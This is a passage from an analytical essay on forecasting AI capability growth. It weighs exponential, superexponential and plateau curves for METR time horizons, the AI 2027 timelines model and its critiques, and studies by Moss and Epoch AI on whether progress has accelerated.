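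Lifland put more trust in the second method, benchmarks and gaps, in which the choice of curve matters much less. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds separate estimates for obstacles such as large codebases and poor feedback. The horizon only has to grow from just under 3 hours to about 90 hours, which is five doublings. With a first doubling time of 3 months, the growth takes 15 months on the exponential curve and 12 on the superexponential one.

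However, the 3-month figure already included some acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic had shortened it partly because doublings might have become faster by then. As titotal pointed out, they also used it in the exponential runs, which were meant to exclude acceleration. The forecasters later agreed that this was not ideal.

### When acceleration begins

In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods and added an appendix on the importance of superexponential growth. For the appendix, he reran the forecasts without a *d* below 1, without the feedback from automated research, without both, and with every run accelerating from the start. He concluded that a *d* below 1 matters much more in the time-horizon method than in benchmarks and gaps, while feedback is important in both. According to titotal, removing the feedback from the original benchmarks-and-gaps model delays Lifland's median by four years.

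The May revision also made the chance of acceleration rise with the time horizon, whereas in April a run accelerated from the start or not at all. According to titotal's account of the code, 25% of runs now accelerate immediately, 10% are subexponential, and the rest grow exponentially until they reach some longer horizon, then accelerate. The weight on acceleration at some point thus doubled from 45% to about 90%. Even so, the change made the time-horizon method's median five months later, because fewer runs accelerated from the start.

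If growth stays exponential until the horizon reaches about 7 hours, one of the possible starting points for acceleration, it takes 22 months to get there from 15 minutes. The remaining doublings to 10 years take another 31 or 32 months. The total of 53 months is about halfway between the 37 months it takes if acceleration starts immediately and the 73 months it takes if growth never accelerates. Two forecasters could therefore both put 90% on superexponential growth and still disagree by more than a year about the date, because they expect the acceleration to start at different points.

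titotal found the delayed start hard to justify. METR's recent data could no longer support it, since these runs assume that growth is still exponential. That leaves only the conceptual argument that long tasks become easier to extend, and titotal saw no reason why it should produce this particular shape.

### titotal's objections to the curve

The April model gave most of its parameters a range of values but fixed the reduction in doubling time at 10%. titotal considered this one of the most influential numbers in the model and thought it arbitrary. With a 20% reduction, the path to a 10-year horizon takes 22 months instead of 37, and with a 5% reduction it takes 51. In May, Lifland added uncertainty about the reduction, and the median moved by only one month. But this widened the prior around much the same central value, so it doesn't show how much the median would move if that value were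 wrong.

In a test reported by titotal, a Reddit user changed only the starting horizon, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can do nothing useful, so a model that predicts it will automate coding within ten years seems not to account for current ability.

The lower start adds about 36 doublings, which take 161 months on the exponential curve but 8 on the superexponential one. The median moved further than the peak because the superexponential curve had less than half of the weight, so the median still depended partly on the exponential runs. If the superexponential curve had been given well over half of the weight, the median would probably have stayed in the 2020s as well.

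The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes and each earlier doubling took longer than the next by the same ratio, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

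This answers the test, but it also means that the starting horizon, the first doubling time and the weight on acceleration have to change together. Lifland had already accepted part of this point when he agreed with Peter Johnson, another critic of the model, that it gave unreasonable results at very low starting horizons. He would have given aggressive acceleration a much lower chance there. The May revision used a rising chance of acceleration partly in response to Johnson.

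titotal also examined the arguments for the curve. One was that AI companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, which Lifland and Jurkovic thought strengthened the case for acceleration. titotal showed that it weakens the case. If older models waited longer for release, the time between one model's training and the next was longer than the release dates suggest, and recent progress was slower than it looks. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

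Another argument was that for humans, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first of these steps should take about 63% as long as the second. titotal doubted that this is true of people and was even more sceptical about language models, because they learn from huge numbers of examples and there are many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might finish a one-week job by copying code, but a one-year job usually needs someone with years of experience.

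titotal was also unconvinced by the recent acceleration in METR's data, which might be a temporary boost or a faster exponential. The forecasters agreed that it was weak evidence and said that they relied mainly on conceptual arguments. titotal went on to show that another three-parameter curve fits the same data about as well and predicts much later dates.

The *AI 2027* website also showed a graph with a steeper curve than the model's. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, compared with 10% in the simulations. titotal learned from Lifland that the timelines model had not produced the graph. The forecasters later found that a coding error had also given the curve the wrong shape. They apologised, but noted that the graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model's central path did. Comparing new results with the graph instead of the model had therefore made their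 forecast look less successful.

### The argument from infinite horizons

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic raised the idea of an infinite time horizon only in a footnote, and they weren't sure it was possible. METR tests whether an AI completes a task, not whether it does better than a person. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, however good the AI is. By December the forecasters had changed their minds, and the idea of an infinite time horizon had become one of their two main reasons for expecting acceleration.

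The argument for faster-than-exponential growth relies on METR measuring a task by how long it takes a human, not by its number of steps or its difficulty. The forecasters expect that AI will one day outperform the best humans at coding tasks of every length, while working at least as quickly and using no more than a proportionate share of computing power. They think such an AI would probably succeed more than 80% of the time at any length, so its 80% time horizon would be infinite. If building it takes a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at that amount. Exponential growth can't reach infinity at a finite amount of compute, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

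titotal rejected the conclusion, because a human with an unimaginably long time could accomplish a great deal, and an infinite horizon would require AI to match all of it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike superintelligence is a finite system. Its horizon might rise from 10 years to 10,000, but would always be finite.

Accumulating errors make this objection more concrete. Suppose an AI has a small, constant chance *r* of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is roughly e^(−*rt*), so its 80% horizon is about 0.22/*r* hours. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, and the horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate is zero.

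The forecasters answer that a capable enough AI would notice and repair its mistakes, so few would be fatal. They give the example of human programmers working 100 times faster than normal, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for a task. If the attempts are independent and the programmers can tell when one has worked, a 1.6% chance of success per attempt is enough for an 80% chance overall. At a million times normal speed, a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt is enough. Both conditions are hard to meet in very long projects, where attempts may all fail for the same reason and success may be hard to recognise. The forecasters call a finite horizon less likely but not negligible.

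Another difficulty is that METR's task times come from people who succeeded, so an AI can outperform humans without having an infinite horizon on METR's measure. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, gave the example of a task that takes an hour for the one person in 10,000 who can do it. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time far outperforms people, but results like this would still put its 50% horizon below an hour. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive and prefers a definition in which a typical worker keeps going until the task is done.

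Lifland's theory predicts that as AIs get better at long tasks, their success rate will fall less steeply with task length. METR can check this, because a less steep fall means a lower β in its formula. Lifland told AXRP that β didn't seem to be falling yet.

Even if the horizon becomes infinite one day, the argument doesn't show when growth will start to accelerate. Kokotajlo acknowledges in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that a forecaster could keep the exponential and add a sudden shift to infinity at an uncertain date. Lifland thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely and expects some acceleration beforehand. That is plausible, but exponential growth could still continue for many years before the acceleration, and a forecast for the next five years depends on how long it continues.

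### General skills for long tasks

The forecasters' other main argument is meant to reveal more about the shape of the curve. It develops the idea from the exchange with Hilton that making a very long task even longer adds few new skill requirements. Short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge, which varies by type of task. Planning and correcting mistakes help at many points in many different long projects, so improving these skills should raise performance on most long tasks at once.

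Hilton's objection that someone has to fit the parts of a huge project together applies here too. If coordination gets harder as projects grow, general skills may have to keep improving just to maintain the same success rate. The forecasters call this argument less precise than the one from infinite horizons. Lifland's intuition is that acceleration becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. That is well above the 15-minute horizon at which half of the April model's growth scenarios, by weight, were already non-exponential.

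A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that both arguments concern how the time horizon responds to greater ability, and that neither shows that ability will grow faster or that AI will need less of it to automate coding. If the same gain in ability simply adds more to the horizon at the top of the scale, an AI could reach a ten-year horizon sooner without being any closer to replacing programmers. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can automate coding. His reply is reasonable if a forecaster can estimate the horizon needed for that without first choosing a curve, but Kokotajlo suspects that the two choices are linked.

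### Separating the corrections from the prior

Fixing the errors and weaknesses that titotal and Johnson found, and making a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of this shift came from changes to the rest of the model, not from a lower weight on acceleration.

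| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Allowing for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Correcting the error in research speed-ups | 9 months later |
| Letting acceleration begin at different horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about the rate of acceleration | 1 month later |
| Raising software's starting share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |

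The effects add up to slightly more than the 27-month total because Lifland estimated each one from a limited number of random simulations. Only the third and fifth rows change the prior on acceleration, and together they account for about a fifth of the delay.

The error in the second row overstated how much AI helps early on. At Lifland's median values, AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06, but the method Lifland had intended gives 1.87. Because this was a plain mistake, people with very different views on acceleration could agree to fix it, but they could not resolve the choice between the exponential and superexponential curves in the same way.

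The December 2025 *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* moved the date again. At Lifland's median parameters, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's superexponential case. Around two of those years come from smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds another year, modeling the computing power that experiments need adds one more, and new parameter values, mostly for the time horizon, add the last. The date moved later even though the forecasters wrote that same month that their original 45% for acceleration had been too low.

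### How *d* works in the December 2025 model

The new model replaces the three separate curves with a distribution over *d*, which has a median of 0.92 in Lifland's settings. It also measures each doubling by the effective compute it requires rather than the time it takes. Lifland told AXRP that he assigns about 90% probability to superexponential growth and 10% to exponential or subexponential growth.

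He chose *d* largely by intuition. He estimated how hard various doublings would be relative to one another, without looking at what his answers would imply for *d*, and then looked for a value that roughly matched. No single value did, because the constant ratio made the curve accelerate too much at short horizons compared with long ones, but he found no better formula that was equally simple. He also gave some weight to past data, which counted against values as low as 0.7. He was unsure how much weight the data deserved, because his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on it.

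Suppose the Automated Coder is 19 doublings of the time horizon away, roughly the growth from half an hour to 130 years. The next table gives the effort required, in multiples of the effort for the first doubling.

| *d* | Effort for 19 doublings | Effort for an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.92 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 19 | never reached |
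| 1.05 | 30.5 | never reached |

Raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 nearly doubles the effort. Lifland noted that a value of 0.99 counts as superexponential but behaves almost like an exponential over this distance. His 90% probability of superexponential growth is therefore not directly comparable with the 45% from April 2025, which was all assigned to a *d* of 0.9. How strongly the new prior favours an early date depends on how much of its probability lies well below 1.

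### Measured effects of changing *d*

Several people have changed *d* in the published model and reported the results. Their figures use different parameter sets and milestones.

| Parameter set | Change in *d* | Milestone | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, December 2025 | his value to 1 | Automated Coder | 2029 to 2034 |
| Website defaults | 0.92 to 0.99 | Automated Coder | to January 2040 |
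| Website defaults | 0.92 to 1 | Superintelligence | July 2034 to after 2045 |
| Preset for arrival in 2027 | 0.85 to 1 | Superintelligence | December 2027 to November 2034 |
| Not stated by Kwa | range not stated | Automated Coder | 2028 to 2049 |

The last row gives the range from Kwa's research note for METR. Kokotajlo replied that with his settings, a *d* of 1 gives an Automated Coder in 2035, far from the late end of Kwa's range. He added that *d* can also exceed 1, which could delay the date indefinitely.

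Part of the difference comes from the horizon each forecaster requires. Kwa thought that a 125-year horizon was far longer than an AI needs to automate most coding. Kokotajlo agreed and uses a lower figure. With 13 doublings to go instead of 19, the effect of *d* compounds fewer times, so raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 increases the effort by 57% instead of 91%.

Slower growth in inputs then pushes the later dates back further. Lifland's model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, about five years after he published it. If effective compute kept growing at a steady rate, the extra effort at a *d* of 0.99 would delay the Automated Coder to about 2034, but the website gave January 2040. Most of the additional delay probably comes from the model's assumption that computing power and staff will grow more slowly in later years, so each unit of effort takes longer to accumulate.

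The same slowdown affects the takeoff that follows the Automated Coder. Kwa noticed that the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years at a *d* of 0.90 to more than 4 years at a *d* of 1. Lifland tested whether *d* was directly responsible. He left it at its default and lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months, which delayed the Automated Coder to almost the same date as a *d* of 0.99 had. Superintelligence again followed a little over four years later. He concluded that *d* lengthens the takeoff mainly by making it start later, when computing power is growing more slowly.

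A shorter current doubling time can also offset much of the effect of *d*. Kokotajlo's exponential forecast of 2034 uses his usual doubling time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that even a pure exponential reaches the Automated Coder in 2030 if the doubling time is about four months, as METR's more recent results suggested. That is only a year later than his superexponential forecast. Someone who rejects acceleration but believes the recent pace will last can therefore forecast nearly the same date as Kokotajlo.

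Kokotajlo also doubts that he should hold his other parameters fixed when he switches to an exponential. He takes a one-year horizon to mean that a model is a better choice than a human for coding tasks much shorter than a year and a worse choice for tasks much longer. Under that interpretation, exponential growth would never produce an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length, but he expects such an AI to exist eventually. To accept the exponential, he would have to interpret the horizon differently, and he might then require a different horizon for the Automated Coder. If the new requirement were lower, the five-year delay would overstate the effect of *d*.

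Kwa's doubts about the measure make the required horizon hard to set. In his comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or would need less feedback. METR has no three-year tasks to test this. In the December 2025 version of the forecast, both *d* and the required horizon depended on judgements about tasks far longer than any that METR had tested. The AI Futures Project changed the forecast's anchors in August 2026.

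## What capability data can say about competing growth curves

The AI Futures forecasters base their case for acceleration on conceptual arguments, partly because they think the measurements are too weak to settle the question. Two studies from early 2026 tested the data more directly. One fitted several growth curves to METR's results but did not identify which was right. The other found that progress had clearly sped up in 2024. Both can be correct, because progress could still follow several different paths to 2028 after a speed-up in 2024.

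### Four curves, one set of results

METR estimates each AI model's time horizon separately, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. Jonas Moss combined the two steps in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which made it possible to replace the straight line with other curves and compare the fits.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Students' marks on an exam depend partly on how hard the questions are, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Moss's version treats AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. It uses the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks.

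METR's calculation treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard. Moss assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but adds a random amount for each task, so one hour-long task can be much harder than another. Each fixed gain in ability then multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, so if ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially.

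Moss tried four curves for ability over time: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. Moss compared them using leave-one-out prediction, which fits the model to all observations but one, takes the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the one left out, and sums the results over every observation. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points across thousands of task attempts, and the average squared errors were nearly identical.

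A leave-one-out gap of 6 points is not equivalent to a Bayes factor of e⁶, or about 400. A Bayes factor depends on how well a hypothesis predicts the whole data set from its prior, whereas leave-one-out prediction uses all the other data to predict each observation. Leave-one-out prediction is also a mild test of a growth curve, because when one result is left out, the AI model's ability can still mostly be estimated from its results on other tasks, whatever the curve.

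The curves differ much more in their forecasts. The table shows when each one reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. Kwa criticised the 125-year figure as a requirement for automating most coding.

| Ability curve | One month, mean date | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
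| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The S-curve levels off so early that it almost never reaches one month. The linear and quadratic curves give dates that differ by 10 months for the nearer milestone and 31 months for the further one. Moss says of the choice between curves, "Your priors rule here." The mean date of a mixture is the weighted average of the curves' mean dates, so Hilton's 5% probability of acceleration would bring the 125-year date forward by less than two months, while the AI 2027 author's 50% would bring it forward by nearly 16.

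The data provided some evidence about the shape of growth. The power-law model allowed for subexponential growth, but its posterior favoured acceleration and gave subexponential growth no support. That result depends on where the data begin, which was the first point METR's staff raised.

### Replies from METR

Thomas Kwa commented that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the older models badly. Kwa guessed that the straight line and a slightly steeper power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then repeated the analysis with all the available models. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank to about 3 points, so the longer record did not make clear which curve was best. It did show a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Moss had considered a line with a breakpoint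 but did not fit one, so none of the four curves included the kind of break that the longer record seems to contain.

A second dispute concerned horizons at an 80% success rate. Moss argued that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. The expected success rate on a randomly chosen task is lower, because very hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated 0.8 minutes for a random task.

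Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so its figure already reflects much of this spread. Moss withdrew the claim that METR calculates the typical horizon, but doubted that it calculates the random-task horizon either. Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times measured from people who completed them.

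This dispute is about the level of the horizon, but it also affects how much the choice of curve matters. Using random tasks instead of typical ones delays an 80% horizon of 125 years by 20 months on the linear curve and by 10 months on the quadratic. The gap between the two curves' dates therefore grows from 34 months to 44.

The public data contain only one human time per task, so Moss had to treat those times as exact and warned that this made all the intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler later allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time hardly changed. The confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. No one has yet tested for the bias that would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers. In that case, the longest tasks are harder than their recorded times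 suggest, and progress on them has been faster than it looks. That would change the doubling time, and possibly the curvature.

### A singularity the data can't date

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, which Moss took to mean that the data contain almost no information about the date.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that over three years the time horizon rises from just under a minute to 4 hours, which is 8 doublings. An exponential can pass through the first and last points, and so can a curve on which the number of doublings after *t* years is

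−*k* log₂(1 − *t*/*T*)

where *T* is the number of years from the start of the data to the singularity, and *k* is chosen to match the last point. The table compares the exponential with two such curves, one with *T* at 20 years and one with *T* at 10. The last column counts the years after the data end until the horizon reaches about 130 years of working time.

| Curve | Horizon halfway through the data | Horizon 18 months after the data end | Years until a 130-year horizon |
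|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15.0 minutes | 64 hours | 6.0 |
| Infinite 17 years after the data end | 13.4 minutes | 94 hours | 4.7 |
| Infinite 7 years after the data end | 11.7 minutes | 170 hours | 3.6 |

Halfway through the data, the exponential is only 28% above the curve with the nearest singularity. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so results from a handful of models can't reliably distinguish the two curves. The observed results are nearly equally probable under every singularity date, so the Bayes factors are close to 1 and the posterior is almost the same as the prior.

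Waiting for more data helps distinguish the curves, at least when the bend is sharp. Suppose a new measurement 18 months later has a 95% interval of a factor of two in each direction. A result exactly on the curve with the nearest singularity would favour that curve over the exponential by about 45 to 1, while a result exactly on the curve with the later singularity would favour that one by only 1.8 to 1. These ratios assume the curves stay fixed, and the evidence will be weaker if both curves in a comparison are refitted to include the new result.

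Some breaks in a trend don't show up in the data until they happen. For example, a run of the May 2025 AI 2027 model may accelerate only above some time horizon. Below that horizon, it gives every result the same probability as an exponential that never accelerates, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1, however precise the measurements and however well both curves fit. A plateau that has not yet begun raises the same problem. METR declines to fit an S-curve partly because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

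### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests growth curves more strictly, using expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a data set, predicted the later results, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. This resembles real forecasting because each curve is fitted only to data from before the results it predicts. Epoch AI measured errors for predictions made several different lengths of time ahead, and used six months as the main one.

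The comparison covered eight curves. One was a single straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and for other models, and one was a line that could change slope at one date if the data justified it. The other five bent upwards, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. None of these five could bend downwards, so the comparison did not include a gradual slowdown.

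Epoch AI ran the test on four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Acceleration |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Acceleration |
| Combined mathematics index | Problems from school competitions to FrontierMath | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No acceleration |

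On the first three, two separate straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The break was therefore both a discontinuity and a lasting change in slope. Epoch AI doesn't attribute all of this to written reasoning. Over the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computation for each answer.

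The conclusion held under several changes to the data. Epoch AI tried using only record-setting models, then only the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also tried two versions with daily values, one of them designed so that more frequent releases by a company would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of curves changed. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well as the best one, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

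WeirdML may differ because it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have had little reason to train for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break could have gone undetected. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

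### After the break

The study is good evidence that a break happened in 2024, at least in those fields. A forecaster can count this break when estimating how often breaks occur and can stop using the old, slower trend as the default for software.

The two-line fit's performance is much weaker evidence about the next break. The fit predicts steady progress at the new rate, but some curves that performed nearly as well predict further acceleration. The six-month test also covers little time, since METR's series has just over two years of results to predict, or four to five separate six-month periods. A forecast of a 125-year horizon must extend several years further.

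The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight. The test on METR's data begins in January 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to. A forecaster using this method then would have extended the old line and missed the break. The fit presumably did well because it adapted quickly once the first few reasoning models appeared, which is useful but doesn't show that it could have predicted them.

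### Start dates, tasks and ceilings

The estimated pace depends on which years the forecaster includes. With the enlarged task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, the estimated doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019 and 131 days for models released from 2023 onwards. Sixteen further doublings would take 8.6 years at the first rate and 5.7 years at the second. The estimate also depends on the task set, as the old one had given 165 days for the period from 2023.

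When growth is averaged over short periods, a single break can look like continuous acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. These figures fit a curve that steepens every year, but they also fit a single switch from 210 to 135 days at the start of October 2024, which would give an average of about 185 days for that year. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, a few weeks before that date.

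Converting ability into human time can also change the shape of the growth curve. Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors had to pass through the rest of that range. Even if their ability rose steadily, their horizons would have grown very quickly within the range and more slowly beyond it. This could explain part of the faster growth after 2023, but not all of it, because Epoch AI's capability and mathematics indices also accelerated and neither uses human times.

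The most troublesome errors affect only the newest models. Inflating only their horizons makes exponential growth look faster than exponential, whereas doubling every model's horizon doesn't change the growth rate. Such errors are likely near the top of a task set, where few tasks remain that the models can't do.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is 3.6 doublings wide, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. If the new measurement in the invented example had an interval this wide, the evidence for the nearest singularity would drop from 45:1 to about 3:1.

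In a March 2026 note, METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails easy tasks, and METR's formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole success curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and because the set had no tasks over 30 hours, there was little data to constrain the curve at the long end.

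The same note examines errors in human times. The longest tasks in a noisy set tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models good enough to complete them. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured the effect and extrapolated backwards to guess what the horizons would be without noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain. But a 36% fall is 0.65 of a doubling, and in the invented example, the exponential and the nearest singularity differed by at most about 0.36 of a doubling within the data. A plausible measurement error could therefore create or hide that much curvature.

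### The newest trends

Kinniment and colleagues also included more open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, consistent with the 3.6-month doubling time given earlier.

Work that depends on judgement was harder for the models. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability on such work, but estimating a growth curve would require scores from several generations of models on the same tasks.

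Internal data from Anthropic point to a more recent break. METR drew on these data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to AI research probably accounted for most of the increase.

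Whether the data suggest a one-off jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz, who favours the faster trend, grants that the public models alone could show a jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. If the analyst adds Anthropic's unreleased models, the later points rise too fast to fit the old rate. If a milestone is four years away at the old rate, doubling the rate would bring it forward by two years, while a jump worth six months of progress would bring it forward by only six months.

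METR's baseline period already includes most of the first year of reasoning models, so a further doubling would be a second break, after the one Epoch AI found. In the middle row of the earlier table of imagined records, counting two breaks in six years instead of one raises the chance of another break within five years from 45% to 60%.

Outsiders can't fully check the new evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The interval is also wide enough to include a fairly modest speed-up. A forecaster could reasonably count this second break at less than full weight and still treat it as a reason to expect faster progress than the public record implies.

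### Easy tasks to check and messy ones

Some forecasters think superexponential growth is already visible on certain tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes this case for software engineering (SWE) tasks in which an AI can easily test its own work and needs few new ideas. The essay estimates that, as of 1 March 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon on such tasks of between a month and several years. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while Redwood had expected about four times.

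The AI writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats, so a mistake rarely ruins the project. The AI can also use the tests to check whether it has succeeded, which addresses one objection to infinite time horizons, that success may be hard to recognise in a long project. In two trials on projects that might take 3 to 30 person-years, AI systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task where good ideas mattered more, the gain was between a few days and a little over a week.

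These results show that AI had reached a high level on such tasks, but estimating a growth curve requires results from more than one date. If time horizons on these tasks have always been 20 times longer than METR's, or 4.3 doublings ahead, they could have grown exponentially all along. Redwood may then have been surprised because it guessed the level wrong. Redwood's mechanism makes acceleration plausible, and its author nearly doubled the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. Measuring whether the gap between these tasks and METR's keeps widening would be a more direct test.

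Naam (2026) reaches the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using tasks inside AI companies. Extrapolating METR's chart with the help of Epoch's index gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

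Part of the gap could come from tasks that nobody can complete, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The slower growth is more relevant to the choice of curve, but four months is only about one doubling at METR's recent pace, which is too short to establish a different slope. If the growth rates are the same, a gap of 133 times means internal work is about 25 months behind the benchmark at 3.6 months per doubling. If internal growth is slower, the delay will keep growing, and a forecast based on METR's tasks will be increasingly early for the work companies do. OpenAI and Google could help determine whether the rates differ by running older models on the same internal tasks, without waiting years for new ones.

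## Plateaus and slowdowns: the weight on breaks in the other direction

If growth on OpenAI's internal tasks stays slow, that will be a downward break. Many forecasts allow for acceleration but not for a downward break, and this omission is easy to miss because it may hardly affect the median.

In the earlier invented example, AI reaches a milestone around 2036 if the trend continues and around 2029 if progress breaks upwards. Suppose progress could also plateau, so that AI never reaches the milestone. A forecaster who gives each kind of break a 10% probability gets the same median as one who gives both zero.

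| Weights | Arrival by 2030 | Median | No arrival by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend 100% | 2% | 2036.0 | 0.1% |
| Trend 90%, upward break 10% | 10% | 2035.6 | 0.1% |
| Trend 90%, plateau 10% | 2% | 2036.4 | 10% |
| Trend 80%, upward break 10%, plateau 10% | 9% | 2036.0 | 10% |

Leaving out the upward break lowers the chance of an early arrival from 9% to 2%, and leaving out the plateau lowers the chance of a very late arrival, or none, from 10% to 0.1%. Each omission is therefore a strong claim about one end of the forecast. The April 2025 AI 2027 model assigned a 10% probability to subexponential growth, but even that curve reaches a 10-year time horizon within 14 years, so the model gave no weight to a true plateau.

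### A plateau forecast from February 2026

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania made the opposite choice in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁*t* + δ₂)))

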